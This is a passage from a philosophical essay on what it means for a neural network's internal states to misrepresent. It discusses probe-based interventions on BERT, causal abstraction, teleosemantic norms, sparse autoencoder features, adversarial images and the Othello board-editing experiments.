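where λ sets how much each control matters. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already nudged activations with a probe in an older kind of language model, which raised its accuracy at choosing between singular and plural verbs from 78.1% to 85.4% on one set of sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats improvements like this as evidence for the third criterion, though it calls the evidence from such studies preliminary.

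A common alternative is to copy in the activations from a similar sentence that the network handled well. Harding objects that this assumes the other sentence's vector is right about the property. Copying also answers a slightly different question from the researcher's. It shows what BERT would have output in the state it was in for the other sentence, not what it would have output if its state had been right about this one.

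### A probe that the network doesn't use

Suppose that the activations carry the part of speech in two places, and that the probe reads one while the downstream part reads the other. An edit could then raise the probe's probability for "noun" to 0.9 and leave the verdict at 0.3. The researcher would wrongly conclude that BERT had not misrepresented the word. Harding reduces this risk by requiring the output of every plausible probe to change, but this helps only if at least one of those probes works similarly to the downstream part. If the downstream part decodes the part of speech nonlinearly, a set of linear probes may not include one that does.

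Allowing any probe at all would be worse. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Under minimal assumptions, if the match between activations and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, every network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for solving it. Some limit on complexity is therefore necessary, but we don't know in advance which limit suits a particular network.

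An edit can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of editing methods often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Such activations could set off a pathway that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour but happens to lead to the predicted output. A random edit of the same size controls for the damage any change would do, but not for a pathway that only this particular change sets off. The same paper tests a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones along the directions that matter for behaviour, and reports better results on synthetic tasks.

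### Properties that change together

The same activations carry information about many properties, and an edit aimed at one may change another. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [...] at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers remove information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives the two verbs about equal probability, as they predicted. But they don't notice that the edit has also scrambled information about how the words depend on each other, which could have had the same effect.

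Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how often this sort of thing happens. They edited BERT's activations for sentences like this one, targeting the number of the subject ("man"). A separate set of probes, which they had trained on different sentences, then checked the results. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the subject's number, and selectivity measures how well it preserved the number of the other noun ("children"). Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean. These are results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

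| Method | What the edit does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the opposite number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets the opposite number, by gradients | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes number, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A selectivity of 0.40 means that the probe's prediction for the other noun moved, on average, by 60% of the largest possible amount. This falls far short of Harding's control condition, and she considers gradient-based edits the closest to her correct intervention. These edits did better in earlier layers, where they were more reliable than AlterRep, but Canby and colleagues found no method that was reliable in every layer.

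The low completeness of the removal methods is less of a problem for Harding. Canby and colleagues measure an edit against complete removal of the information, whereas the ablate condition only requires the probes to become less certain. Harding criticises INLP for doing too much, since it aims to remove everything a linear probe could find, which can also damage information about other properties. Weaker edits should do less damage, but their effects on the output may be too small to detect. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which more powerful edits make it harder to tell whether the output changed because of the target property or because of collateral damage.

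Sometimes no edit can change one property without also changing another. This might happen with "waltzes" in the sentence about John, where the word is both a noun and the object of "danced". The researcher can then look for sentences in which the word has only one of these properties, such as "Waltzes bored John", where the noun is the subject. If that fails too, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the network represents.

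### Supplying an answer that was missing

Suppose the probes had given "noun" and "verb" a probability of 0.5 each. An edit that raises "noun" to 0.9 lowers the divergence from 1 bit to 0.15 and might well improve the verdict. If it did, the original vector misrepresented the word by Harding's definition. But the vector favoured neither label, so it would be more natural to say that it didn't represent the word's part of speech and that the researcher added this information.

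Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it, but she applies the distinction to the pattern of activations as a whole. On her account, the pattern fails to represent the part of speech if it carries no information about it. But a pattern can carry plenty of this information overall and still include some vectors that carry none.

Two further checks would help, both using edits that her framework already allows. The first is to move the probes only as far as an even split, which in the original example raises "noun" from 0.2 to 0.5. The divergence from the true label falls from 2.32 bits to 1 bit, while the probe's uncertainty rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, so the edit counts as both a correction and a removal. If the verdict improves at the even split, the vector had been favouring "verb" and this was doing harm, because the edit removes a wrong answer without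 supplying the right one, and a blank vector has no wrong answer to remove.

The other check is to create the error in a sentence where it didn't occur. Researchers could take "The band played waltzes until midnight", which BERT accepts, and change the state so that the probes read it as "verb" instead of "noun". If BERT then rejects the sentence, that supports the claim that the downstream part treats this state as meaning "verb". It doesn't show that the same thing went wrong in the sentence about John, so it is best to do both checks.

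### Finding one error and finding none

If a correction passes all these checks, then BERT misrepresented "waltzes" on that occasion. One confirmed error is enough to meet the third criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Failing to find an error proves much less, because error could still be possible.

The network may not have made the error yet. If it misrepresents a word once in every 10,000 sentences, a test on 1,000 independent sentences has about a 90% chance of finding no such error (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If a network performs its task perfectly, researchers have no failures to correct, so they can't run the test. Even when a vector is wrong, correcting it may not improve the output. Harding notes that if the vector comes from an early layer, later parts of the network may compensate for the change, or the edit may cause strange behaviour that builds up from layer to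 layer. She suggests looking at the effect on the next layer's predictions instead of the final output.

A test that looks for improved performance after a correction also misses errors that don't affect the task. Yetman describes a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so the test would find no misrepresentation, even though the map is wrong about the side streets.

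Researchers could introduce an error rather than wait for one. Geiger and colleagues do this with a small circuit that compares two pairs of items and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. One of its variables has the value 1 if two faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and someone sets this variable to 0, its value is wrong, and so is the output if the rest of the circuit works properly. They take this to show that the variable can misrepresent.

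If errors of this kind are enough, though, almost any state that meets the first two criteria will also meet the third, because a researcher can force almost any state into error, just as the experimenter can with an electrode. If the criterion instead requires an error that the network makes unaided, it is more demanding, but the absence of a known error is no reason to think that a state fails it. Either way, the criterion does little to distinguish states that represent from states that don't.

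### Building blocks

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reach a similar conclusion about beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four requirements for a language model's internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Accuracy corresponds to Information, and their use requirement to Harding's, but they call the misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes because a state that marks sentences as true or false can obviously mark a true sentence as false. This is right for states with that content, but it doesn't show that the criterion is redundant when researchers are still trying to find out what a state represents.

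Yetman, who leaves misrepresentation out of his own conditions, argues that neither success nor failure follows from the state alone. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while the driver with the bad map reliably arrives. This is a good objection to the preprint's claim that misrepresentation is precisely what explains failure. It is weaker against a criterion that requires only the possibility of error, since both maps could be wrong about something. Yetman also notes that knowledge can't be false but is surely representational. A defender can reply that a state of the same type could have been false, in which case it would have been a mere belief.

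Yetman's objection to tying representation to a task is stronger. On Harding's definitions, a pattern represents a property relative to one task, such as judging grammar. But if BERT represents parts of speech, that should also help explain how it translates or summarises, much as owning a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city. Yetman accepts that this isn't a serious fault in a method designed for particular experiments. Researchers could also repeat the procedure on several tasks. A correction that improved the output on all of them would be better evidence than one that worked only for grammar.

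Geiger and colleagues raise a difficulty that more tasks would not remove. A network could behave exactly like their circuit, except that one pair of different items puts it into the state it normally has for "same". It is natural to call this a misrepresentation, but a slightly more complicated circuit with the exception built in would match the network perfectly, and by that circuit's standards the state is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, with "same, or this odd pair" in place of "horse or cow at night". Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some descriptions of the network, for instance because they are simpler and predict better, to others that may be more accurate.

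The same choice arises in the "waltzes" example. A rival property could include every noun except "waltzes" after "danced". Relative to that property, BERT's vector was right and there is nothing to correct. The improvement in the verdict favours "noun", because the network would have done better by treating "waltzes" like other nouns. But "better" depends on the measure of success Harding stipulated at the start.

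Harding doesn't claim to have solved this problem. She describes the three criteria as "important building blocks in a theory of representation", not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and says that they do little to settle exactly which content a state has. Theories of content can fill in the details differently. For example, some teleosemantic theories deny that a state misrepresents when an unusual environment, rather than the system, is at fault. Her procedure would register an error whether the fault lay in the environment or the system, as long as the correction improved the output.

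In a footnote, however, she tells language-model researchers that in practice they can treat the criteria as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. This is reasonable advice if it leads them to test for Use instead of relying on a successful probe. It is riskier for the third criterion. A researcher who took that criterion as necessary, and then found no errors, might deny that a very accurate network represents anything. One who took the three together as sufficient might settle on "noun" as the content without checking whether "object of the verb" also meets the criteria. It is safer to report an error relative to a stated content and task, and to list the rival contents that the experiment ruled out.

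## Deciding what counts as an error in a trained network

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes a network that removes noise from photographs. When it receives a grainy picture of a cow at night, its "horse" pattern becomes active and it produces a clean picture of a horse. Most people would call this a mistake, but the network only did what its weights and the input made it do, so the result is a mistake only by some standard. A norm of correctness supplies that standard by fixing which uses of a state are right and which are wrong. Harding's procedure takes its norm from the researcher. The norm could also come from the network's training, the tasks it reliably performs or the success of its predictions, and the same activation can count as an error under one of these norms but not another.

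### Stipulating a task

A researcher can stipulate that the network's task is to restore the scene in the photograph, and score each result by how closely it matches a clean original. The picture of a horse then scores badly. This norm is explicit, other researchers can apply it, and it works even if nobody recorded how the network was trained. It is often all a user needs. A farmer who counts horses with a camera wants to know how often the count is wrong, and doesn't need to know what the network's states mean.

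However, another researcher can stipulate a different task. If the task is to warn a guard about large animals near a fence, the same activation was correct. Nothing inside the network favours one task over the other, just as nothing inside Dennett's coin machine made quarter-balboas a mistake. A stipulated norm measures how well a state serves somebody's purpose. Finding out what the state means apart from that purpose requires a norm that the researcher didn't choose.

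### What training selected

During training, a loss function scores the network's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss. On this extension of teleosemantics to networks, a pattern means "horse" if training shaped it to become active when horses are present, and it is wrong whenever it becomes active when none is present.

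The analogy with evolution is imperfect, because mutations are random and weight adjustments are not. That difference does little harm. A function is supposed to explain why a state is there, and lowering the loss explains this at least as directly as survival does in a frog. Training can also leave better records than evolution. Nobody knows how many pellets the frog's ancestors met, but a company that kept its training data can count the night cows:

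| Night cows in the training data | Effect of the "horse" response to them | Verdict on the response now |
|---|---|---|
| Many, with the label "cow" | Raised the loss | Error |
| None | None | Unsettled |
| Many, with the label "horse" | Lowered the loss | Correct, as a response to "horse or cow at night" |

The verdict in the last row is odd because a mistake by the people who labelled the pictures becomes part of what the pattern means. The middle row is probably the most common case, since any training set leaves out most of the situations a network will be used in. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the same problem for brains. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one.

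The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. If a friend points out the cow's horns and the response to night cows then stops, the response was a malfunction. Researchers can run this test on a network by training it further. But they could also train one copy of the network to separate night cows from horses and another to group them together. The copies were identical when the cow appeared, yet the same response would be a malfunction in one and correct in the other. Future selection helps only if something other than the researcher's choice determines the further training.

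It is also unclear whether training selects for a content as simple as "horse". The loss depends on the final output, and another commenter points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to an odd mix of things, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, provided it had enough of these components in the right arrangement. Each weight gets its own adjustment, but that adjustment depends on the current values of all the other weights. Wu notes a related limit on teleosemantics: selection can fix a state's content only where later processes already use that state in an organised way. Early in training, later layers may not use a pattern consistently, in which case training cannot select it for any definite function.

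### Tasks that the whole network performs

Shea starts from what a whole system achieves. On his account, an outcome is one of a system's task functions if the system produces it robustly, across different inputs and circumstances, and something has stabilised it. Natural selection, learning from feedback and the system's own persistence can stabilise an outcome, and deliberate design can play the same role. The contents of internal states help to explain how the system achieves the outcome.

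The denoising network restores many kinds of scene despite many kinds of noise, and training stabilised this ability because bad restorations raised the loss. If that makes restoring scenes a task function, and the horse pattern contributes to it by tracking horses, then the pattern misrepresented the cow as a horse. This holds even if the training data included no cows at night, because the task covers scenes in general.

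However, whether the network has made an error depends on how one describes the outcome. The network also reliably restores scenes like those in its training data, and if that is its task, a night cow may fall outside it. Robustness helps somewhat, because if the network restores thousands of unfamiliar scenes and fails mainly with night cows, the wider description captures more of what it does.

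Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Shea's account to criticise the claim that large AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for convergence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. If two models both treated cows at night as similar to horses, their agreement would not show whether both were mistaken or both were grouping large animals. They recommend asking what the activations contribute to a particular task.

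### The success of predictions

A standard of error based on prediction doesn't depend on a system's history. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that a "horse" response to a cow is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. The commenter prefers this to an account based on functions because perceptions can be wrong about things that never mattered for survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

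The proposal is in one respect easier to apply to a language model than to a person, because we have to work out what a person expected before we can judge their prediction. A language model gives an explicit probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and we can compare these probabilities with the token that follows. One comparison shows little, because a model that gives "horse" a probability of 0.3 has not made an error if the next word is "cow". But over many cases, words that the model gives a probability of 0.3 should come next about 30% of the time.

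Bad predictions do not show which internal state was wrong, and a false state can lead to good predictions. Another commenter notes that someone who takes a cow for a horse may correctly predict that other people will see a horse too. Whether a state counts as an error therefore depends on which predictions are used to judge it. For a language model, it matters a great deal whether those predictions are about the world or only about the text.

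### A text predictor that outputs a falsehood

Suppose that, in a model's training texts, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss in bits is

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q).

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when the model gives the true answer a probability of q = 0.7. At q = 0.99, the loss would be 2.00 bits. Training therefore favours a model that outputs "Sydney" three times in ten if it picks words according to their probabilities. The resulting sentence is false, but the model has done what its training rewarded. A speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that such a model misrepresents only relative to people's understanding, like a false entry in Wikipedia.

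One reply is that the objection concerns the model's output, and a different standard may apply to its internal states. In a summary of their work for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes give states content about the things the text describes. Their best case is a model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game. Such a model may develop states that track the position on the board, because this helps it predict the next move. If one of those states represents a piece as being on the wrong square, the state is wrong about the board, even if the predicted move is legal.

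This is persuasive for board games, where the moves in the text fix the position. It is less persuasive for the capital of Australia, because a model can predict the text better by tracking what writers believe. Such a model might contain one state that correctly tracks the capital and another that correctly tracks a common mistake about it, and could then output "Sydney" without misrepresenting anything.

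Another reply is that most modern chatbots undergo further training, which changes what counts as an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so, some of which can involve the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same question by criteria such as truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements. On this view, if it still outputs "Sydney", it has failed at that function and misrepresents.

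The weak point is that the rankings depend on what people believe. If they think Sydney is the capital, they will reward "Sydney". Training always rewarded approved answers, but it rewarded true ones only when the people ranking them were right. That history seems to favour "what people approve of" over "what is true". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can have a function it often fails to perform, as when prey animals raise many false alarms. They are right, but this doesn't settle which of the two functions the model has. The case for truth is stronger when people check the answers against independent evidence, or when feedback comes directly from the world. The later summary mentions models that control robots, whose training links perception and action to whether the action succeeds.

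The 2023 paper also suggests that a prompt can set a standard. If the prompt pairs several colour names with their numerical codes, the model can learn the pairing and apply it to a new colour, and a wrong code is then an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research that compares this kind of learning with a virtual form of gradient descent. But the standard lasts only as long as the prompt and depends on its examples. If the examples all swap red and blue, the task may be to swap them too, and the true code would then be an error.

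A critic could say that all these standards still come from people, who write the training texts, choose the loss and rank the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state gets its content from whether it has any. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and depend on others for their ability to think about it, but their thoughts are about uranium whether or not anybody interprets them. This distinction answers the objection about dependence on people. A reader of the summary raises a different question, which is how a fine-tuned model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that engineers tune to keep something such as a temperature steady. The distinction doesn't explain why tuning should give content to a network's states and not to the controller's.

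### A network assembled by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. The duplicate, known as Swampman, behaves like an ordinary person but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that teleosemantics seems to give Swampman no content, and calls this "an arguably bad result".

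A trained network's weights are a list of numbers, and a random number generator could, with extremely low probability, produce the same list. If the trained network labels a photograph of a cow "horse", a network with the same architecture and the randomly generated weights would go through the same activations and give the same label.

| Source of the norm | Trained network | Chance duplicate |
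|---|---|---|
| Stipulated task of restoring scenes | Error | Error |
| What training selected, if "horse" | Error | No content, so no error |
| Shea's task functions | Error, if the task covers the scene | No settled content at first |
| Fine-tuning that rewarded accuracy | Error, if it shaped the state | No content, so no error |
| Success of predictions about the animal | Error | Error |

The obvious objection to the historical norms is that no experiment on the two networks would reveal a difference between them. One of Harding's corrections would improve both pictures equally, and the horse pattern's activity explains both outputs equally well.

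A defender of the view that content depends on history can reply that content explains both the trained network's output and why it is good at restoring pictures of horses, since training kept the pattern because it tracked such pictures. The duplicate has this ability only by luck. According to Landau and Keren, Shea responds that Swampman acquires content once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. A duplicate with fixed weights can't learn, but somebody might test it, find that it restores photographs well and keep it for that reason, much as the Pepsi franchise chooses a coin machine because it accepts quarter-balboas.

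That reply is enough to defend historical norms against the Swampman objection. But these norms have a practical drawback, because nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a state is wrong. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can carry out all of Harding's interventions but can only guess what training selected.

### Fifteen inputs out of sixteen

One could instead look for the algorithm that a network carries out and count departures from it as errors. Geiger and colleagues develop this approach with their matching-pairs circuit. The circuit takes two shapes and two faces, each with the value 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible inputs. One gate outputs 1 if the shapes match, another outputs 1 if the faces match, and a final gate outputs 1 if the first two gates agree.

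Now take a network that agrees with the circuit on 15 of them. The exception is 0 0 1 0, two matching shapes followed by a smile and a frown:

| Input | Shapes match | Faces match | Circuit's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Researchers can find where the exception arises by copying an internal state from one input to another. In 0 1 1 0, neither pair matches, so the output is 1. Suppose they replace the state that compares the faces with the corresponding state from 0 0 1 0. If the output changes to 0, the copied state acts as the network's state for matching faces normally does. If the output stays at 1, the copied state was the normal one for faces that differ, and the fault lies later in the network.

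If the output changes, the copied state is an error according to the simple circuit, but correct according to a fitted model with the condition "the faces match, or the input is 0 0 1 0". The fitted model also predicts the network better. It predicts the output correctly for all 16 × 16 = 256 ways to pair an input with an input to copy from. The simple circuit is wrong in the 16 cases where the copied state comes from 0 0 1 0, so it is right in 240, or about 94%.

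Geiger and colleagues give simplicity as one reason for still preferring the circuit. Its gate for faces needs a table with four rows, while the fitted model's version depends on all four inputs and needs 16. Simplicity alone isn't decisive, because a complete description of the network that uses the circuit must also specify the exception, which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The fitted model already includes those 4 bits. Both descriptions therefore contain the same information, but they differ in whether the exception counts as part of the algorithm or as a departure from it.

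A different exception would remove the advantage in simplicity. If the network treated a smile followed by a frown as a match regardless of the shapes, it would agree with the circuit on 12 inputs. But a different gate that outputs 0 only for a frown followed by a smile would then fit perfectly, and it would also need just four rows.

Prediction gives a better reason. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned the task with faces and then sees arrows that point up or down. If the child has learned a general way of comparing pairs, they should manage the new version too. We can test the network the same way if it can take arrows as input. If it compares arrows correctly, including the combination that corresponds to 0 0 1 0, the exception was peculiar to one input and "same" describes the state better. If the exception recurs with arrows, it is part of how the network compares things.

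Geiger and colleagues also consider whether the larger system treats the odd output as an error and tends to correct it. If it does, the simple circuit describes what the network is moving towards. This argument is more convincing when the network already learns from its mistakes than when researchers choose the corrections.

They accept that good explanations depend on what people want to explain. An engineer who needs to know what the network will do with 0 0 1 0 should use the fitted model. So whether the network made an error depends partly on the purpose of the description. But once the purpose is to predict new cases, which model does better does not depend on anyone's preferences.

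### When every algorithm fits

So far there have been only a few models to choose between. Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to translate a network's activations into new variables before comparing them with an algorithm, since networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. If researchers allow any reversible translation, they run into the theorem that makes every algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove it under five assumptions:

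- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm give the same outputs.

The last assumption matters for the matching-pairs example. The theorem applies only to algorithms that reproduce all 16 of the network's outputs, which excludes the simple circuit because it disagrees with the network about 0 0 1 0. The algorithms it does cover include some that never compare the two faces as a separate step. The odd output is correct by the standard of each of these algorithms, so an unrestricted search for a perfect fit will produce many standards by which the network made no mistake.

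In experiments, flexible translations succeeded even when the network couldn't do the task. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The two smallest language models that Sutter and colleagues tested never learned to do this, but a translation could still match them to an algorithm for it. The match was perfect for models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the translation had in effect learned the task itself.

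But the translation failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the training sentences. This supports Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that researchers can find it or that it will work on other inputs.

Restricting translations to linear functions avoids the theorem but still allows some false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose its value is −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are" (these numbers are invented).

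- "The man next to the counter" gives the activations (−1, −0.5).
- "The woman next to the counter" gives (+1, −0.5).

The model correctly chooses "is" for both sentences. A researcher then defines a feature that lies halfway between the two directions, and copies its value from the second sentence to the first. This adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, +0.5). The verb changes to "are" because the researcher's feature created a connection between gender and the choice of verb. The model never used the neuron, but the change makes it look as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural. The same paper reports finding such "parasite features" in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

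*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between two models under interventions doesn't show where the simpler model's variables are located in the network. So to claim that a particular state is wrong, a researcher needs evidence about that state as well as about the algorithm.

### A "horse" feature that also responds to cows

Researchers often find features automatically, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few components at a time. They then label each component by looking at the inputs that activate it. If a component with the label "horse" also becomes active for night cows, the network may have made a mistake, but there are at least three other explanations:

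| Explanation | What is happening | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring artefact | The component responds to night cows, but the network's own horse state does not | The response disappears with another method or a new training run of the autoencoder |
| Bad label | The state tracks something else, such as a horse-like outline | The new label predicts responses to statues and mules better than "horse" does |
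| Mixed feature | The state helps with both animals, and other states tell them apart | The network handles night cows well, and worse without the feature |
| Mistaken network | Later layers treat the cow as a horse | The output contains a horse, and correcting the state removes it |

It makes sense to look for artefacts first, because the other checks assume that the component corresponds to something in the network. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. In the commenter's example, the autoencoder's component responds to raccoons because of how the autoencoder learned, while the network's real cat detector might never respond to them. Coincidences are also more likely in large networks. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations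 and a property grows with the size of the model.

Researchers easily produce bad labels because they choose from categories they already have. But one can always find a label that covers every response, and it will always remove the error, as the fitted model did with 0 0 1 0. Another commenter therefore goes too far in blaming the whole problem on researchers' choice of labels, on the grounds that "looks like a horse" would have covered the night cow without any error. A new label must predict responses to pictures that the researcher didn't use to choose it. It should also fit what later layers do. If they add a mane and a saddle, they are using the state as more than an outline.

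English may also lack a word for what a network represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that networks have partly "alien" contents, which track what matters for prediction or reward without matching human concepts. A researcher could then mistake a network's correct use of an unfamiliar category for an error about horses.

To tell a mixed feature from a mistake, researchers can remove the feature while the network processes pictures of cows at night and see whether the restored pictures improve. Suppose the restored pictures differ from the clean originals by 0.20 on average. If the difference falls to 0.12 without the feature but stays near 0.20 after a random edit of the same size, the feature was making the restoration worse. If the difference is instead 0.05 and rises to 0.14 without the feature, the feature was helping.

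The results will not always be so clear. A feature might help the network draw four legs but also make it add a mane, so it is worth replacing "horse" with "cow" as well as removing it. A commenter also points out that later layers may correct a detector's errors, so that the detector is wrong about the cow but the final picture is right. Removing the response might then do no harm, unless the later layers are set up to subtract it. In that case, removing it would cause a new fault that looks just like the loss of a useful mixed feature.

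The same commenter suggests practising on small networks with known faults. Researchers could give a network a noisy signal and penalize misses more than false alarms, so that the best strategy includes a detector that responds too often. They would then know which errors to expect and could check whether their methods find them.

Another commenter doubts that the distinction matters. If an accurate description of the feature predicts everything the network does, the commenter argues, a safety researcher doesn't need to know whether some of the responses are "wrong". This is reasonable for inputs the researcher has tested, but the four explanations suggest different remedies and different expectations about new inputs. Training on more pictures of cows at night might correct a mistaken network, while a bad label requires no change to the network.

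### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives it the wrong label. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results to get a score for "horse". An attacker who changes every pixel by only 0.01, in the direction that favours "horse", raises the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. A picture of a cow that scored −2 now scores 3. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the probability of "horse" rises from 12% to 95%.

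If an attacker alters a picture of a cow so that a classifier labels it "horse", the classifier has made an error, provided its task is to name the animal. It is harder to decide what, if anything, its internal state got wrong. The state may track a fine texture that people can't see but that usually appears in pictures of horses. In that case, the attacker added the texture to the picture, the state represented the texture correctly, and "horse" was a bad label for that texture.

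Evidence suggests that some attacks work this way. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and other researchers altered pictures until a classifier gave them new labels, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with the categories.

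A classifier shown a cow with an added texture can be right about the texture and still be wrong to infer "horse" from it. Dennett similarly suggested that a frog's eye might be right about a dark patch while a later stage is wrong about a fly. Whether the later stage is wrong depends on its own norm. If people trained the classifier with labels for animals and use its answers to make decisions about animals, "horse" is an error. If training only rewarded it for matching labels on ordinary photographs, its history may not settle how it should respond to the altered cow.

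Other attacks may exploit a quirk of one network by pushing its activations into combinations that natural pictures never produce. Researchers can compare these activations with those for real horses, and try the same picture on separately trained networks. If many of those networks also label it a horse, they have probably learned the same pattern from their data. If only the original network does, and its activations look unlike those for any real animal, there is less reason to say that its state falsely represents a horse. The state may have no settled content, even though the output is plainly wrong.

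## Explaining a network's mistakes by wrong internal states

Suppose a network that has learned to continue records of board games outputs an illegal move, and someone explains the mistake by saying that the network misrepresented the board. If this explanation is true, we can predict which other moves the network is likely to get wrong in the same position, and correcting one internal state would fix them. But a network could also output an illegal move with an accurate internal board, or with no internal board at all.

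### Three ways to make the same mistake

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers read the board with probes and then edit it, as Harding proposes:

| Explanation | What the probes read | If researchers correct the board | If researchers falsify the board in other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is wrong | A false board | The illegal move disappears | The moves fit the false board |
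| The state is right but ignored | The true board | There is nothing to correct | The moves fit the false board |
| No relevant state exists | No clear board | There is nothing to correct, though supplying a board might help | The moves don't follow the edit |

The last column matters because probes can read information that a network never uses. A network counts as ignoring its internal board only if it normally uses that board to choose moves and fails to do so on this occasion. If edits to the internal board never affect its moves, the accurate board is a by-product, and the network has no relevant state for choosing moves.

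### Editing a network's Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, and the model had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without games that began with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

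Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to read the board from the model's activations, and the best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. They then edited the activations so that the probes read one disc as the other colour. Suppose it is black's turn and a row contains "empty, white, black". Black can play on the empty square because that would trap the white disc. If an edit makes the probes read the white disc as black, this row no longer has a disc to trap, so the model should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal.

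The experiment used 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, the error was the number of moves that appeared in only one of two lists, the legal moves and the model's top N predictions. The edit reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. Each wrong prediction counts twice, because it also leaves a legal move out of the top N, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong predictions per 100 positions.

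A low score here means that the model's moves fit a false board. The experimenters caused these errors by changing a correct internal state to a wrong one, which shows that a false board is enough to produce the expected illegal moves. They did not repair a mistake the model had made on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's own rare illegal moves had the same cause.

When Li and colleagues edited one layer, the next layer could restore the disc's original colour, so they had to repeat the edit layer by layer. This looks a little like the self-correction that Bickhard requires, but it may only mean that later layers recomputed the board from activations that the edit had not changed.

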